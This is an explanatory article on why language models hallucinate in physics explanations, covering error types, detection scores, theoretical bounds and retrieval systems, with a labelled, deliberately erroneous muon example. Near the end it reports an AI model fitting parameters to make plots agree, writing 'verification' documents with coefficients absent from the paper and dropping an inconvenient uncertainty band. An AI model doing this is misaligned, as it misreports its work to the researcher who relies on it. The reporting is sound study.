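# Hallucination in language models' physics explanations: causes, detection and the role of external knowledge bases

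## What counts as an error in a physics explanation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its physics explanations can read like a good textbook but contain false statements, such as a wrong constant, a law used where it does not hold, or a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. They disagree about why models produce them, how well people can detect them without checking other sources, and how much it helps to give the model reliable documents.

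The program splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, often billions of numbers. Training adjusts them so that the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text get a high probability. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) identifies this objective as the most basic reason for hallucination, because training aims at a plausible continuation of the text, "not a true one".

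Both "microseconds" and "nanoseconds" fluently complete the sentence "A muon at rest lives on average for 2.2", and physicists often use both units, but only "microseconds" is true. Developers later train the model on sample answers and human ratings. This makes it more useful, but raters may give high marks to a wrong answer that looks convincing, as Hanada points out. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, or search the web. Both can raise accuracy, but the resulting text is still a prediction.

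### True, and supported

Alansari and Luqman's survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for this stricter definition, under which a model that answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated, because the answer warns the reader. Most of this research fits a working definition of hallucination as a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Studies still differ in what they count, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

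The words "false or unsupported" cover two separate questions. The first is whether the statement is true. The second is whether a source supports it, which applies only when the model was given one, such as a passage that the user pasted in or a search returned. Researchers call a supported statement grounded. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the addition is not grounded if the source does not contain it.

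The opposite case, an answer that matches its source but is wrong, is worse for a physicist. Suppose a lecture handout misprints the muon's lifetime as 2.2 nanoseconds and a model repeats the figure. The answer is grounded but wrong by a factor of a thousand. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case among 45 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol usually missed. On one theoretical physics problem, three of the model's four attempts copied a minus sign from a published paper. The paper is correct, but it computes a related quantity whose sign does not carry over to the one in the question. Someone who checked only whether the minus sign was in the paper would have accepted the answer.

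### Four kinds of error

An explanation is easier to check in pieces. A claim is one statement in it that a reader can check by itself, and most false claims in physics explanations belong to one of four kinds:

- a wrong fact or number, such as a constant, a unit or a measured value that differs from the accepted one;
- a wrong relation or derivation step, such as a false exponent, a lost sign, or an equation that does not follow from the one before it;
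- a law or result used outside its conditions, where the law itself is sound but the situation does not meet its assumptions;
- an invented or corrupted reference, meaning a paper that does not exist, or a real one with the wrong authors, title, year or journal.

Alansari and Luqman count algebra mistakes as hallucinations, though not everyone would. One of their examples is a model that gives 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5. A false line does much the same harm to a reader who trusts the explanation, whether the model recalled a fact incorrectly or made an algebra mistake.

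Researchers who grade models on physics problems use similar lists of errors. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a set of problems from frontier physics research, separates errors of formula or concept from invalid derivation steps and from calculation mistakes. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), which concerns small language models, has a category for a wrong governing law or a principle "applied outside validity conditions". Neither list has a category for errors in references. Both allow for answers that miss what the question asks for, a failure that the four kinds above leave out. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem in which all four attempts found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals instead of their sum. A claim-by-claim check of such an answer could find nothing false until the last line.

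The third kind is the hardest to see, because every formula in the text may be correct. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. All four attempts applied a center-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments landed. The fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not describe the system at a single instant. The argument therefore needs an assumption that the problem does not supply.

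### An example with four errors

The following example explains why physicists might build a collider for muons, which are heavy, unstable relatives of the electron. It was made up for illustration, and the letters mark its errors.

> A muon at rest lives on average for only 2.2 nanoseconds (a), so the machine must accelerate muons before they decay. Charged particles on a circular path lose energy as synchrotron radiation, and at equal energy and radius this loss falls with the square of the particle's mass. A muon is about 207 times as heavy as an electron, so it radiates about 43,000 times less (b), and a muon ring can reach far higher energies than an electron ring of the same size. Because muons radiate so little, the detectors record almost no background from the beam (c). Halvorsen and Petrescu confirmed this in "Background-Free Detection at Multi-TeV Muon Rings", *Journal of Collider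 Design*, 2019 (d).

Error (a) is a wrong number, with nanoseconds in place of microseconds. The Particle Data Group's summary table *Leptons* (Navas, 2024) gives the muon's mean life as 2.1969811 microseconds. A fast muon lives longer in the laboratory by the factor γ = E/mc², its energy divided by its rest energy. *Heavy Vector Triplets at a Muon Collider* (2026) notes that this stretches the lifetime to about 0.1 seconds at 5 TeV. In that time a muon near the speed of light travels about 31,000 kilometers, or about 3,000 laps of a ring 10 kilometers around. If its mean life were in nanoseconds, it would complete only about three laps, too few for a practical muon collider.

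Error (b) is a wrong relation. The explanation uses the square of the mass, but at equal energy and radius the radiated power falls with the fourth power. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), which physicists prepared for the 2026 update of Europe's particle physics strategy, gives the power as proportional to E⁴/m⁴. Based on the masses in the Particle Data Group's table, a muon is 206.77 times as heavy as an electron. The square of that ratio is about 43,000 and its fourth power is about 1.8 billion, so the explanation understates the advantage of muons by a factor of about 43,000.

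The mistake is a natural one. For a particle with charge q that moves at nearly the speed of light under a sideways force F, a textbook form of the power is

P = q²γ²F² / (6πε₀m²c³),

where ε₀ is the electric constant and c the speed of light. Only m² is visible. At equal energy and radius F is the same for both particles, but γ contains another factor of 1/m, and squaring it supplies the two missing powers. Checking the arithmetic would not expose the error, since 207 squared really is about 43,000.

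Error (c) applies a result outside its conditions. Low synchrotron radiation means little background from that source, but muons also create background when they decay on the way around the ring. According to *Muon Collider* (2026), about 58,000 muons decay in every meter of beamline each time a bunch passes in a 10 TeV machine, producing energetic electrons and positrons. Designers therefore put cone-shaped shielding around the beams on both sides of the collision point. Even so, *Enabling searches for long-lived particles at a future 10 TeV Muon Collider* (2025) estimates that on the order of 100 million low-energy neutrons, photons and electrons leak into the detector at each bunch crossing. The constructed explanation has it backwards, since background is one of the main problems of the whole design.

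Error (d) is an invented reference. The authors, the title and the journal do not exist, though all three sound right. Such references reach real manuscripts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references to existing titles and measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. For the preprint server arXiv, where many physicists post their papers, they estimated the excess at 0.39% of references by August 2025. The method estimates a rate and cannot show that any single reference is invented.

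Models can also corrupt references to real papers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first authors of real papers, including papers on quantum computing, and asked for complete bibliography entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Some of the others had one wrong field, such as a page number. In others, the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different entry.

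### Why a right answer is not enough

The main conclusion of the muon example, that a muon ring can reach higher energies than an electron ring of the same size because muons lose less energy to synchrotron radiation, is true. A grader who checked only that conclusion would give full marks to a text with four errors.

Most physics tests for language models grade only the final number or formula, because it is easy to compare with a key. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a "solution hack" as a correct answer that the model reached by using a shortcut in place of the step the problem was meant to test. In physics, the most common shortcut was to guess a formula from memory, plausibility or dimensions, and then fit or check the constants. About 5% of the correct physics answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all now have newer successors,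 were hacks. The share is small partly because a guessed formula in physics is usually wrong and so is marked incorrect. It is also a lower bound, because the automatic detector found only 58% of the physics hacks that human experts had confirmed.

A derivation can also be better than its final answer. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately on Olympiad problems. Language models acting as graders split each response into steps and marked every step as correct, partly correct or wrong. They graded the derivation that the tested model had written, since a physics problem often has several valid solutions. Every tested model scored higher on steps than on final answers, so a wrong result often followed a partly sound derivation. For someone who wants to learn physics from the text, the steps matter more than the final answer. Many explanations, including the muon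 one, have no final number to grade.

### Terms for checking and scoring

A knowledge base is a chosen collection of documents, tables or linked facts outside the model that a program can search. For *Agentic hybrid RAG for evidence-grounded muon collider analysis* (2026), Jiang, Fu and colleagues built one from the scientific literature on muon colliders. A model works closed-book when it answers from what it learned in training, without searching. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues switched off web search and all other tools in their tests. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks sufficient knowledge or evidence. Jiang and colleagues included unanswerable questions in their test set to see whether a system would abstain.

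Work on detecting errors often uses two measures. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose a program splits the muon explanation into ten claims, four of them false, and scores each claim. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one false and one true claim, and if the false claim scores higher in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

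F1 applies once the detector has to decide which claims to flag. If it flags five and three of those are false, its precision is 3/5 and its recall, the share of all false claims that it caught, is 3/4. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.67. Some researchers multiply the result by 100. An F1 figure needs the share of errors beside it: a useless detector that flagged all ten claims would still score 0.57 on this explanation, while its AUROC would be 0.5.

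### Three views of the cause

Researchers explain errors like (a) to (d) in three ways. These explanations are compatible, and many researchers accept more than one. Some stress that models lack knowledge, especially of rare or recent facts, and recommend supplying it from a knowledge base when the model answers. Others, including Hu and colleagues, stress that models often have the relevant facts but misapply them, which calls for better reasoning and checks on each step. A third group blames training and testing that reward a lucky guess but give no credit for "I don't know", and would change the scoring so that abstaining scores higher than a confident error.

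## The view that models lack the knowledge and should be given it

Many physics facts are hard or impossible to learn from training text. Some appear in only one or two specialized papers, and others were published after the model was trained. Others are in documents that an outside model was not trained on, such as the internal technical notes of a large experiment. The model's parameters may not contain the answer to a closed-book question about any of these facts, but the model will often answer anyway because it is built to continue text. On this view, the error starts with missing knowledge, and the remedy is to give the model the right document before it answers.

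If this view is correct, a model should be more accurate about facts that appear more often in its training text. Researchers have tested this prediction in several ways, though mostly outside physics.

### Accuracy on rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran the classic test of how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant training documents, using an earlier generation of models. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when about ten such documents existed and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The count is rough, since only a third of the matching documents checked by hand contained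 enough information to answer the question.

Rare questions might be harder, so the researchers ran two checks. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, whereas the models did worst on them. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell most on the questions that originally had many matching documents. This suggests that frequency itself causes the difference in accuracy.

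Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. If that trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these facts, nearly six million times as many as it had. This estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor guide to today's models. Giving a model the paragraph that contained the answer helped much more, and the model was then no less accurate on rare facts than on common ones.

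*NanoKnow* (2026) finds the same pattern in weaker form, using a small model whose training text can be searched. The model's closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. When the model received a relevant passage, its accuracy depended much less on how frequent the answer was.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked three models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and checked each stated fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of the facts from OpenAI's GPT-5 for the most-viewed subjects, depending on the type of subject, and 50% to 63% for the least-viewed. Part of this gap may come from the checking method, since a short page on an obscure river leaves out many true facts. When the checking program could also use other Wikipedia pages,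 the support rates were 66% to 76% for the most-viewed subjects and 53% to 62% for the least-viewed, which narrowed the gap by almost half.

Models are not always less accurate about rarer subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the known facts about the least popular subjects and 47% about the most popular ones, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose with popularity. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 writes more cautiously about subjects it has seen little of. Missing knowledge limits what a model can get right, but whether the model guesses when it lacks knowledge also depends on how its training rewarded guessing.

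The evidence closest to physics comes from references to papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and found that 19 of the papers did not exist. The other 81 entries matched the real ones more closely when the paper had more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Entries for papers with more than about 1,000 citations were nearly word for word. The sample is small, and citation counts are only a proxy for how often a reference appears in training text.

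Even with web search, the models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on recent papers than on highly cited ones. They conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory, but one of their checks complicates this. On artificial intelligence papers, GPT-5 scored 59.7% on those from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026, although its training data ends before both years. They attribute the drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers yet. Knowledge can therefore be missing from the search index as well as from the model.

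Asking a model to check its own work does not make up for missing knowledge. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) reports that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo caught fewer of its own false statements when the subject was obscure.

### The Kalai-Vempala bound

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) supports this view with a mathematical proof that a model which predicts text well must produce some false statements, even if its training text contains none.

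The proof concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements. In their sense, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability.

It also concerns arbitrary facts, which no one can derive from a rule. Physics has many, such as which paper reported a measurement or which sample a group cooled on a particular day. Suppose the training text is a million documents, each stating one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear exactly once. The once-only share is then 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 20%.

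The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule from 1953, uses the share of documents containing a fact that appears only once to estimate the chance that the next document will state a fact not seen before. If a fifth of the documents so far contained a fact that appeared in no other document, about a fifth of the next documents should contain new facts.

Real text contains new facts about 20% of the time, so a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training text. But the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. For every paper that reported a measurement, there are countless plausible combinations of authors, title and year that match no such paper. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

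In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts / number of plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. With a million documents the last term is 0.007. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every true fact, the term before it is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model would then be wrong in at least 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%, of the arbitrary facts that it generates.

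A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. A model that only repeated facts from its training text would make no errors of this kind, but it would assign no probability to the new facts that make up a fifth of real text. Its miscalibration would therefore be about 0.20, which would lower the bound to zero. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers already move in this direction when they train a model further after it has learned to predict text. In GPT-4, this further training reduced hallucinations and worsened calibration. Kalai and Vempala stress that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

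Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in very simple models, which generated film records by choosing each item (an actor, a film, a director) based on the one before it. As the once-only share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It rose only half as fast because miscalibration increased too. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40%, and it often helped in fine-tuned language models too.

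The bound does not cover results that can be derived. Anyone who knows T = 2π√(L/g) can work out that a pendulum 1.37 meters long has a period of about 2.35 seconds, even if nobody has ever written it down. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. The false power law (b) in the previous section's muon example is an error about a fact of this kind. The muon's lifetime (a) has to be measured, but it appears in so many texts that the bound does not explain that error either.

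The invented reference (d) is less clear. Nobody can derive which paper reported a result, so references are arbitrary facts. But Kalai and Vempala expect most references to appear more than once, in other papers, publication lists and indexes. The share that appear only once should then be low, so the bound implies hardly any errors. Yet models do invent references, and Niimi's results suggest that generated entries keep becoming more accurate until a paper has hundreds of citations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may not have enough capacity to store so many details. If so, looking facts up in a database would help even if the database contained nothing beyond the training text.

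The proof's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also fits physics poorly. A physicist can often tell a promising new material from a hopeless one before anyone has made it. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) added a group of unseen candidates that the known facts make plausible but do not settle. A model that proposes these candidates makes, on average, one discovery for every false statement if each has a 50% chance of being true, and one for every four if the chance is 20%.

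They also trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties. Models whose training sets had more facts that appeared only once made more correct proposals, as checked against data from after their training. Removing rare facts from the training text to reduce hallucinations might therefore also reduce useful guesses.

### How retrieval supplies the knowledge

Retraining a model every time new papers appear is impractical. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged. Instead, a program searches a knowledge base for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question. Large experiments such as DUNE, CMS and ATLAS have RAG assistants for their internal documents. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics*, built one for published physics that shows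 each step clearly.

Kumar and Kumar built their collection from a public dataset of arXiv papers, keeping those in the categories of particle physics phenomenology and high-energy astrophysics up to the end of 2025. They stored only the title and abstract of each of the roughly 250,000 papers.

Next, a small neural network called Specter2 turns each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents what the text is about. Its developers trained it on citations, so that papers which cite each other get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the program embeds that too and compares it with every paper by cosine similarity,

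cos(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's list and d the paper's. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. With only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96. Kumar and Kumar also tried two larger networks, one of them more than five times the size. All three placed papers from the same field near each other about equally well, so they kept the smallest.

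A second search uses a formula called BM25, which gives a paper a higher score the more often the question's actual words appear in its title and abstract. Rare words count for more than common ones, and a correction for length keeps long texts from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

Physics questions need both searches. Acronyms, symbols and instrument names carry much of a question's meaning, and an embedding can blur them. BM25 matches them exactly, so it finds abstracts that name the VERITAS telescope array. But it misses paraphrases. A question about "the muon's anomalous magnetic moment" shares only one important word with an abstract that uses only "muon g−2". Symbols can also be ambiguous. In the muon example, γ was a particle's energy divided by its rest energy, but it can also stand for a photon or for an angle that describes how matter and antimatter differ,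 so a search for the symbol alone would return abstracts using any of the three meanings.

The program now has two ranked lists, and their scores are on different scales. It combines them by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only the positions:

score = 1/(k + rank by meaning) + 1/(k + rank by keywords), with k = 60.

Suppose the search by meaning ranks one passage 1st and the keyword search ranks it 40th. With k = 60, its score is 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264. Another passage, ranked 3rd and 2nd, scores higher, at 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320. With k = 0, the first passage would score 1 + 1/40 = 1.025 and the second only 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.833, so one first place would outweigh a second and a third place combined. Setting k to 60 makes the top positions nearly equal in value, which favors passages that both searches rank highly.

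The program then reorders the combined list with a reranker, a network that reads the question and one paper together and scores how well they match. This is more accurate than searching by embeddings but too slow for the whole collection. Embedding search is fast because the program computes each paper's embedding in advance, without seeing the question.

A language model then judges which of the best 100 papers are relevant. Kumar and Kumar used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. Its choices depended heavily on the order of the list, so they ran this step seven times, with the list in its original order, reversed and in five random orders, and kept every paper the model picked at least once. For one of their test questions, this left 28 papers. The method avoids missing a paper because of its position, but it also keeps any irrelevant paper that the model picked even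 once.

Finally, the same model receives the question and the selected titles and abstracts, and writes a report of four or five paragraphs with citations.

### What the search finds

Kumar and Kumar tested the search with about 2,400 questions of each type, which another language model wrote from individual abstracts. The table gives the share of questions for which the first ten results included the paper whose abstract the question was written from.

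| Type of question | Meaning only | Meaning and keywords | With reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics: a specific claim | 0.391 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| Particle physics: the main finding | 0.381 | 0.836 | 0.923 |
| Particle physics: vague, exploratory | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.422 |
| Astrophysics: basic | 0.294 | 0.712 | 0.869 |
| Astrophysics: intermediate | 0.449 | 0.872 | 0.947 |
| Astrophysics: technical | 0.463 | 0.885 | 0.941 |

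Adding the keyword search helped more than reranking in every row. Reranking helped most at the top of the list. For questions about a specific claim, it raised the share of questions with the right paper in the first three results from 0.629 to 0.917.

These figures probably overstate how well the system works, especially the keyword search, because a question written from an abstract tends to reuse its words. Real users haven't read the abstract, so their questions may be more like the vague ones, for which the search missed the right paper more than half the time. However, a broad question can have many good answers, and the test counted only one paper as correct.

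The larger limitation is that the system indexes only titles and abstracts. Kumar and Kumar consider this enough for short literature reviews, because an abstract usually gives a paper's motivation and main findings. But physics explanations often need more. The assumptions behind a formula, the steps of a derivation and most measured values appear only in the body of a paper. A model given only the abstract has to supply these from memory, so it can still hallucinate them. Kumar and Kumar plan to add full text.

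The researchers checked reports in their own fields and found the statements accurate and the citations correct. This is encouraging for such a small model, but they were grading their own system on a handful of questions and did not measure whether it made fewer errors than a model without retrieval.

### Papers, tables and graphs

The form of the knowledge base also affects what a search can find. The simplest form is a collection of papers cut into chunks, short pieces that the program stores and retrieves as units. It is easy to build and update, and it keeps the reasoning and conditions that surround a result. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (McGreivy, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) describes its weaknesses, based on 834 publications from the LHCb experiment at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory. A chunk can resemble the question in wording but concern something else. Chunks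 from different papers, placed one after another, can suggest connections that do not exist. No single chunk contains a pattern that emerges only across many papers.

Their first alternative keeps each paper's structure by storing it as a tree, with the abstract at the top, sections and subsections below it, and paragraphs, captions and equations at the ends of the branches. A search starts from the abstract and works down through the relevant sections, so it is less likely to return a paragraph that merely sounds right. A model judge rated 10% of the resulting answers as poor, compared with 25% for ordinary chunks. The share rated satisfactory or good rose only from about 42% to just over 50%.

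A program can look up an exact entry in a table of measured values without having to search for similar text. The Particle Data Group's tables, which gave the muon's lifetime in the previous section, list an accepted value and its uncertainty for each quantity. Such a table can also contain numbers that appear in none of the original papers. Suppose one experiment measures 10.0 ± 0.2 and another 10.6 ± 0.4. If the two are independent and each is weighted by 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty, the average is 10.12 ± 0.18. A search through the two papers would return 10.0 or 10.6, and a model might present either as the accepted value.

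A table can help with errors like (a), a wrong number, but it does not show when a formula applies. It can also contain errors. While checking river lengths, Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikidata, a public database of facts, listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156. A model that copied the Wikidata entry would be wrong by a factor of about 100, even though its answer was grounded in a source.

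A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things such as a measured quantity, the particle decays used to measure it and the main sources of uncertainty. It can answer questions that no single paper answers. McGreivy and colleagues tested theirs with a question about which decays are best for measuring the angle γ and which uncertainties would dominate. The graph linked 17 papers to that quantity. The model judge rated its answer as good, and the answers from chunks and from trees as only satisfactory.

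The graph is difficult to build. A language model first extracts a small graph from each paper, and then a program has to recognize when different papers refer to the same thing. McGreivy and colleagues compare names by keyword and descriptions by embedding, much as Kumar and Kumar combine two searches, and a language model makes the final decision. This worked for γ, but Δm_s, which describes how fast certain particles turn into their antiparticles and back, appeared in the graph four times. A search that finds one copy can miss the papers attached to the others.

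Turning users' questions into graph queries was also unreliable, so the researchers showed results only for examples that a person had checked. They recommend that experimental teams check the graphs of their past papers and publish a checked graph with each new one, which would take much more work than collecting abstracts.

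## The view that models know the physics but misapply it

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for error (b) in the muon example, the false power law. Standard textbooks contain both the formula for synchrotron radiation and the definition of γ. A model could state both correctly and still conclude that the loss falls with the square of the mass, because it failed to substitute one into the other. On this view, many errors arise when a model combines facts it already has. Giving the model another document may not help in such cases, and the remedy is to check the reasoning.

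### Knowing both facts and missing the question

Hu and colleagues designed a direct test of this idea, though their main questions concern scientists rather than laws of physics. They searched profiles linked to Wikipedia for pairs of very similar scientists and had Gemini write a description that fits both. A further fact then rules out one of the two. In their example, a model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, given a description of a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because his name so often appears next to relativity.

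For each of the 2,925 questions, the researchers also asked two short questions separately. One tested whether the model knew the fact that rules out the wrong scientist, and the other tested whether it knew that the right scientist fits. A model that answers both correctly but still chooses the wrong person had the knowledge and failed to use it.

The researchers tested four model families with less and with more reasoning before the answer. They also repeated the test with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Most of the model families now have newer versions. The table gives the error rates in percent.

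| Model and setting | Names only | Names only, both facts known | Profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90 | 18.99 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22 | 2.62 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.23 | 34.46 | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoner | 10.56 | 6.04 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15 | 2.59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76 | 7.91 | 0 |
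| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26 | 6.25 | 0 |

Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors came on questions for which the model had answered both short questions correctly. At most 5.5% came on questions for which it had missed both. Gemini's low error rates are less reliable than the other models' rates because Gemini helped write the questions.

The last column weakens the claim that giving models more text may not help. The models made almost no errors comparing two facts when given the profiles, but they often failed when they had to recall the same facts first. A knowledge base would help with questions like these, even though the model already knows all the facts needed.

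A second set of 500 everyday questions provides stronger evidence, because each question contains the decisive condition. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on this set were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These questions have no missing fact for a retrieved passage to supply. Many physics problems are similar, since they describe the whole situation and need only familiar laws.

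### Why a common association can win

Hu and colleagues suspect that the wrong answer wins when it belongs to an association that was more frequent in the training text. In a follow-up, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, write the odds of a right answer as

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(r) / π(w)] × [P(question | r) / P(question | w)].

π(r) and π(w) measure how common the associations behind the right and wrong answers were in training. The second factor compares how strongly the question's wording goes with each association. Other things being equal, if the wrong association is ten times as common, the wording has to favor the right one by more than ten to one. The formula assumes that the model answers correctly once it selects the right association.

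To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues further trained three open models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. When a shared fact appeared more often with one person in a pair, the models' later answers favored that person, and this bias grew with the imbalance. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, but nobody has run the same experiment with physics formulas.

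They also sorted errors by apparent cause. On the questions about scientists, they attributed 43% of errors to missing knowledge and 35% to a distracting association. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 21% and 47%. The sorting rules differed between tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that misapplied knowledge accounts for a larger share of errors in problems that require several steps.

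### Physics problems that a strong model kept missing

Ansari and colleagues describe three patterns in the 45 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol usually missed, but they do not count how many questions fit each.

Sometimes the model answered a related question instead of the one asked. In the attempts described in the first section, it found the right three numbers and then added up their reciprocals. In another problem, about sodium light passing through a double slit, the model used the wavelength it was told to leave out in all four attempts. Its formula was otherwise equivalent to the correct one.

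The model also overlooked cases that the question allowed. In one problem, a parameter t sets how readily electrons hop between sites. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the system is superconducting. But the question allows t = 0, where the electrons cannot hop and so cannot carry a current. They can still form pairs, which may be why the claim looks safe, but pairing alone does not make the system superconducting.

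In other problems, the model applied a valid result where it doesn't hold. The exploding projectile from the first section is the simplest case. As a constructed example, suppose a shell moving horizontally at 30 m/s bursts 20 meters above flat ground. One half flies upward at 15 m/s and the other downward at 15 m/s, while both keep their horizontal speed. With g = 10 m/s², an unbroken shell would land after 2 seconds, 60 meters farther on. If the center-of-mass argument applied, the halves' landing places would also average 60 meters. They average 75 meters, because the lower half lands after 1 second, at 30 meters, and the upper half after 4 seconds, at 120 meters.

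The center of mass does follow the original path until the first piece lands. Then the ground exerts a force on that piece, and the argument no longer holds. Any mechanics textbook would confirm the theorem, so retrieving one could make the wrong answer look better supported. A better collection of papers would not have prevented the minus-sign error either, because the three attempts that made it copied the sign from a correct paper.

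### A supervised research calculation

Longer calculations give a model more chances to make mistakes. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one done by Claude Opus 4.5, which now has much stronger successors. Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised the work using only text prompts. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The aim was to correct the prediction at the Sudakov shoulder, a point in the C-parameter's distribution where the standard approximation fails.

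The project produced a publishable paper in two weeks, when Schwartz would have expected it to take a year. But the first full draft, which looked professional, used an incorrect factorization formula, the formula that splits the calculation into parts that can be worked out separately. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. All the later results depended on it, and Schwartz needed hours to find the problem. Once he told Claude that the collinear part was wrong and needed a new derivation, Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculation.

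Another error resembled the false power law in the muon example. According to the draft, low-energy radiation changes C in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Claude derived the relation from scratch, it found that the change depends on the square of a momentum component. Claude also kept returning to textbook conventions after he had specified others, and it simplified formulas to match examples that did not fit the case.

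Some of the errors are harder to describe as misapplied knowledge. Claude adjusted parameters to make plots agree, wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper, and dropped part of an uncertainty band because it looked too large. These errors fit better with the view that training rewards answers that look right.

Standard cross-checks exposed many of the bugs. One compared an expansion of the result with a simpler calculation that it should reproduce. Another tested whether the prediction depended on an arbitrary energy scale. Claude did not know which checks to make, but it completed each one in about five minutes once Schwartz named it. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) describes the same gap. Models showed some ability to analyze special cases on request, but their ability to find useful ones unprompted was underdeveloped.

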